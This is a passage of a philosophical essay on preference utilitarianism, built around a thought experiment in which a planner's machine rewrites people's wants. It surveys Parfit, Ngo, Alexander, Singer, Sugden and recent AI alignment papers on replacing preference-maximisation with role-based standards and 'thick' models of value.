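One might refuse to discuss the machine. In a debate about personal identity rather than ethics, the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that science fiction could show what our words require in circumstances we have never had to describe, and Parfit thinks Wittgenstein would have agreed. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a device that destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars. He concedes that Quine might be right if we had no reactions to such a story. But most of us have strong beliefs about whether the copy would be Parfit. These beliefs are about ourselves rather than our words, and they also apply to our actual lives.

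His defence also applies fairly well to the planner. People who recoil from the machine seem to believe that it matters how someone came to want a thing, and not only whether she gets it. They apply the same belief to propaganda and advertising. But Parfit went on to argue that some of our beliefs about identity are false. So a strong reaction to an imaginary case shows what we believe, but we still need an argument that the belief is true.

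Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, also distinguishes technically impossible cases, like copying a brain exactly, from deeply impossible ones, like iron that floats. The planner's machine seems only technically impossible. If Sobel is right, an adviser who has lived every possible life and can still judge them all from one viewpoint may be deeply impossible. Defenders of idealised preferences are therefore in a weak position to object that their critics' examples are far-fetched. So is Hare, because his argument relies on hypothetical cases in which we change places with other people.

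In 2011 Jakob Elster (not Jon Elster, who wrote *Sour Grapes*) considered two complaints about outlandish imaginary cases. The first is that principles meant to guide us in this world needn't work in others, and the second is that we can't grasp very strange cases well enough to judge them. A preference utilitarian can hardly make the first complaint if she says that satisfying preferences is what makes any act right. The second is more serious in some cases than in others. Nobody can picture 10²⁰ people, so our reactions to gambles involving them deserve little trust. The planner example is much easier to imagine. We may picture the planner's subjects as dazed or drugged, which the example rules out, but we can correct for that.

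### A theory with a limited range

Engineers still use Newton's physics to build bridges, although it fails at very high speeds. Preference utilitarianism might similarly be a good guide to ordinary choices, but one we should not apply to the machine.

Ngo's thesis of moral indefinability is that no ethical theory can both give acceptable answers to every dilemma and be as simple, precise and free of arbitrary exceptions as we would like. Our moral feelings evolved under many pressures, some contradictory, to help our ancestors live together. We shouldn't expect principles based on those feelings to give consistent answers to problems our ancestors never faced. Moral concepts also lack exact boundaries, much as we can't say precisely when a table becomes a desk. A theory may therefore have to leave some important questions open, or apply one principle when the number of lives at stake is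 below some threshold and another when it is above.

Ngo came to think that any precise account of which preferences it is good to satisfy would lead to conclusions he couldn't accept. He prefers a loose idea of welfare that includes preferences, happiness and some standards of his own. In *Scope-sensitive ethics*, Ngo (2021) tries to keep what he finds most appealing in utilitarianism. On his view, we should favour actions that increase the things that intuitively make individual lives good or reduce the things that make them bad, and favour them more strongly when the effect is much larger. Curing a million people therefore matters far more than curing a thousand, but we don't have to maximise a single quantity. Ngo could refuse the machine because wanting the sky to be blue doesn't intuitively make a life good, but he would then be relying on the reaction that Hare asks us to distrust.

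Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, offers an explanation of why standards that agree in ordinary life diverge in extreme cases. He starts with a statistical point about pairs of measures, such as grip strength and arm strength. The scores below are invented.

| Person | Grip strength | Arm strength |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 |
| B | 30 | 29 |
| C | 40 | 41 |
| D | 50 | 48 |
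| E | 60 | 66 |
| F | 66 | 61 |

The two measures have a correlation of about 0.98 and rank 14 of the 15 pairs of people in the same order. They disagree only about the order of E and F, the two strongest. A child who learned the word "strong" from the first four people could have either measure in mind, and neither she nor her teacher would know which until she met the other two.

Alexander thinks we learn "happiness" in this way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when surveys ask about positive emotions. Moral theories diverge much further than these measures do. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Most people want to follow all the theories at once, so when the theories diverge, every theory's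 conclusion appals them.

This fits the planner well. As long as wants are hard to change, giving people what they want is almost the same as making sure their wants are satisfied. The machine separates the two by making wants easy to change. Forbidding every change in what people want would be no better, since it would end most education.

One reader of Alexander's essay objected that if we had no real standard for extreme cases, we would be indifferent to them, not disgusted. Another answered that we may still have a strong first reaction even when careful reflection leads us to no judgement. If so, Alexander's explanation survives the objection, but we can't use it to determine whether the planner would be doing wrong.

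### Where to draw the boundary

A defender who limits the theory has to say where it stops applying and why it stops there. John Q (2026) argues in *Utilitarianism* that Bentham and Mill offered a guide to public policy for an existing community and the children who would actually be born into it. He thinks Sidgwick went wrong in the 1870s by turning this guide into a rule for every individual act and every possible population. In the comments, the philosopher Chris Bertram replies that utilitarianism can't be rescued by simply decreeing that its absurd conclusions don't count. He adds that the proposed boundary is unclear, because a policy affects which children will be born. John Q answers that attempts to build a rigorous theory with no restrictions tend to end in impossibility theorems, as they did in the theory of voting. If so, every usable theory has limits, and having them is not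 a special defect of utilitarianism.

That is a good reason to expect a boundary, but it doesn't help us find one. Physicists know where Newton's theory fails because they have a better one. Using relativity, they can calculate that Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed. Moral philosophers have no agreed successor theory from which to calculate the error.

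One could decide which cases count by how closely their world resembles ours, instead of by how likely they are. A contributor to the website AskPhilosophers points out that a morality designed for our kind of life can't easily exclude very unlikely events in a familiar world, though it can more easily exclude a world unlike ours. By that test we may set aside galaxies full of robots, but not the mug, the Allais gambles or Nora's decision about having a child. The theory would therefore already be in difficulty with cases clearly within its scope.

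We could instead say that the theory applies only where the decision leaves people's preferences alone. This excludes the machine for a reason based on how the theory works. But schools, advertisements and friendships also change preferences, usually a little at a time. Suppose the planner replaces one preference a month. No single replacement is more drastic than the effect of a successful advertising campaign, yet after 100 months he has replaced every preference. Applying the theory to each small change would justify the whole rewrite, but excluding all such changes would leave us unable to use the theory to judge much of ordinary policy.

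In *Just Better Utilitarianism*, Häyry proposes a liberal utilitarianism that does not add up different people's interests and gives no answer when their basic needs conflict. Other methods have to settle those cases, and he considers it honest rather than weak to admit this. A preference utilitarian who took the same attitude to the machine would still need some other basis for answering the planner, because a theory that gives no answer doesn't forbid the planner to switch the machine on.

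### Singer's move to pleasure

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended a hedonistic utilitarianism close to Sidgwick's. Like Hare, Singer had started from the idea that ethics has to be built out of preferences because there are no objective truths about what is worth wanting. He changed his mind partly because of Parfit.

In one of Parfit's examples, a man cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt and will hate it when it comes. His preferences rest on no factual mistake and need not contradict one another, so Harsanyi would apparently have to respect his choice. Parfit thought the man has a reason to avoid the agony whatever he now wants. Once Singer accepted that some reasons don't depend on what a person wants,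 he no longer had his original ground for treating preferences as basic. He and de Lazari-Radek concluded that only states of consciousness are good or bad in themselves.

Hedonism solves many of the problems in earlier sections. The stranger's cure doesn't benefit Parfit if he never hears of it, and Kate gains nothing from the red tree. Robots that feel nothing have no claim on us, however many paperclips they want. Contradictory mug prices aren't a problem either, because a hedonist needs people's choices only as evidence of how they feel. A hedonist also has no reason to use the planner's machine, since it leaves everyone's mood unchanged.

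However, a second machine might flood people with pleasure while they lie in bed, without changing their preferences. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a similar machine that produces a stream of enjoyable illusions. In Hare's theory, it matters whether people would want such a life, and he thought this was an advantage. For a hedonist, people's refusal matters only through its effect on how they feel, so a planner who could overcome the practical obstacles ought to connect everyone to the machine.

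Some of our resistance to this may be attachment to what we are used to. In experiments published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about the real world said they would stay in the simulation. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as they usually say, we would expect nearly all of them to leave. But about half did want to leave, and a hedonist has to call that choice a mistake unless they would have been happier outside.

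Hedonism also has the problems that come from adding and maximising. These include replaceability, Nozick's utility monster, huge populations of barely happy people, and tiny chances of enormous totals. A planner could still replace contented people with ecstatic ones. The sadists who never learn of the woman's suffering no longer count, because they get no pleasure from it, but the pleasure of a large enough audience watching her could outweigh her suffering. Measuring pleasure in a mind very unlike ours is at least as hard as measuring how strongly it wants something.

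### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, stops trying to measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. As Collins (2018) describes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden instead asks which arrangements would be in each person's interest to accept if everyone else accepted them too. He looks for those that give people the most opportunity for mutually beneficial exchange, and he defines opportunity without referring to what anyone prefers.

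In its simplest form, his opportunity criterion says that a person is better placed if she can have everything she could have before and something else. Suppose the university lets students sell their mugs back for five dollars. Each owner could already keep her mug, and now she can choose the money instead. That is an improvement whether the mug is worth $7.12 or $3.12 to her, even if she changes her mind before deciding whether to sell. In the cafeteria, Joe has the same opportunity whichever food is at the front.

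Sugden would still allow some government intervention, such as cooling-off periods for hurried sales and rules that make firms state prices clearly. He even considers compulsory saving for retirement, because people who save nothing can later vote to have others support them. But he doesn't count calorie labelling as a failure if customers read the labels and still order the large breakfast.

The criterion avoids contradictions by making far fewer comparisons. If the university simply takes the mugs and pays five dollars, each owner loses one option and gains another. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. It also doesn't help Ron, who already has the opportunity to take the right medicine. Collins wonders how well people spot exchanges that would benefit them, and finds Sugden's answer to this less clear than his answer to the worry about having too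 many choices.

The planner's machine changes what people want but not what they can do, so by the criterion alone they lose nothing. Sugden's objection has to rest on the other half of his view, which is about whom he is advising. When critics ask what he would do about other people's unhealthy diets, he answers that he is "not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one". He advises people about their common interests, and those who value their present aims would have little reason to accept the machine. If the planner instead sold a preference-changing pill to anyone who wanted it, he would be adding an option, and Sugden could approve.

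### Agreed standards for particular roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reach a related conclusion about artificial intelligence in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Much research on making AI systems act in line with human values assumes that people roughly maximise a utility function, and that a system serving many people should maximise their combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both assumptions, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which they may be unable to put on one scale, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

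"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We already treat human roles this way. We can agree, without adding up anyone's preferences, that a teacher may try to give pupils a love of reading and that a tax inspector should not try to do the same for taxpayers.

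On this approach, we would ask whether the people affected would agree to a role that included the power to rewrite them. Presumably they would not. But the planner could use the machine before the negotiation, so we would also have to consider when people agreed and what had shaped their views. The people negotiating may also have very unequal bargaining power, and animals can't negotiate at all.

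Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, try to supply part of what is missing. They point out that a ranking of options looks the same whether a person puts work before family out of ambition or because of social pressure. They want richer descriptions, called thick models of value, that record why people care about things and how their values fit together. Such a model should distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one produced by manipulation.

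They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that much remains to be done. Most of the 94 frequently cited papers they read on aligning AI with human values, dating from 2016 to 2024, did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The sample probably leans towards work based on preferences, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known studies, three of which are about training systems on human feedback.

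The test of endorsement also brings back Carlsmith's question of which idealised self should do the endorsing. The rewritten townspeople would endorse their new preferences after any amount of reflection, so we have to ask the people they were before. This gives a clear enough answer for adults, since nearly all of them would refuse, but none for newborn babies, who have no earlier values to consult and can't take part in any negotiation. If the planner used the machine only on newborns, we would need some other reason to stop him, one that still allowed parents to bring up their children.
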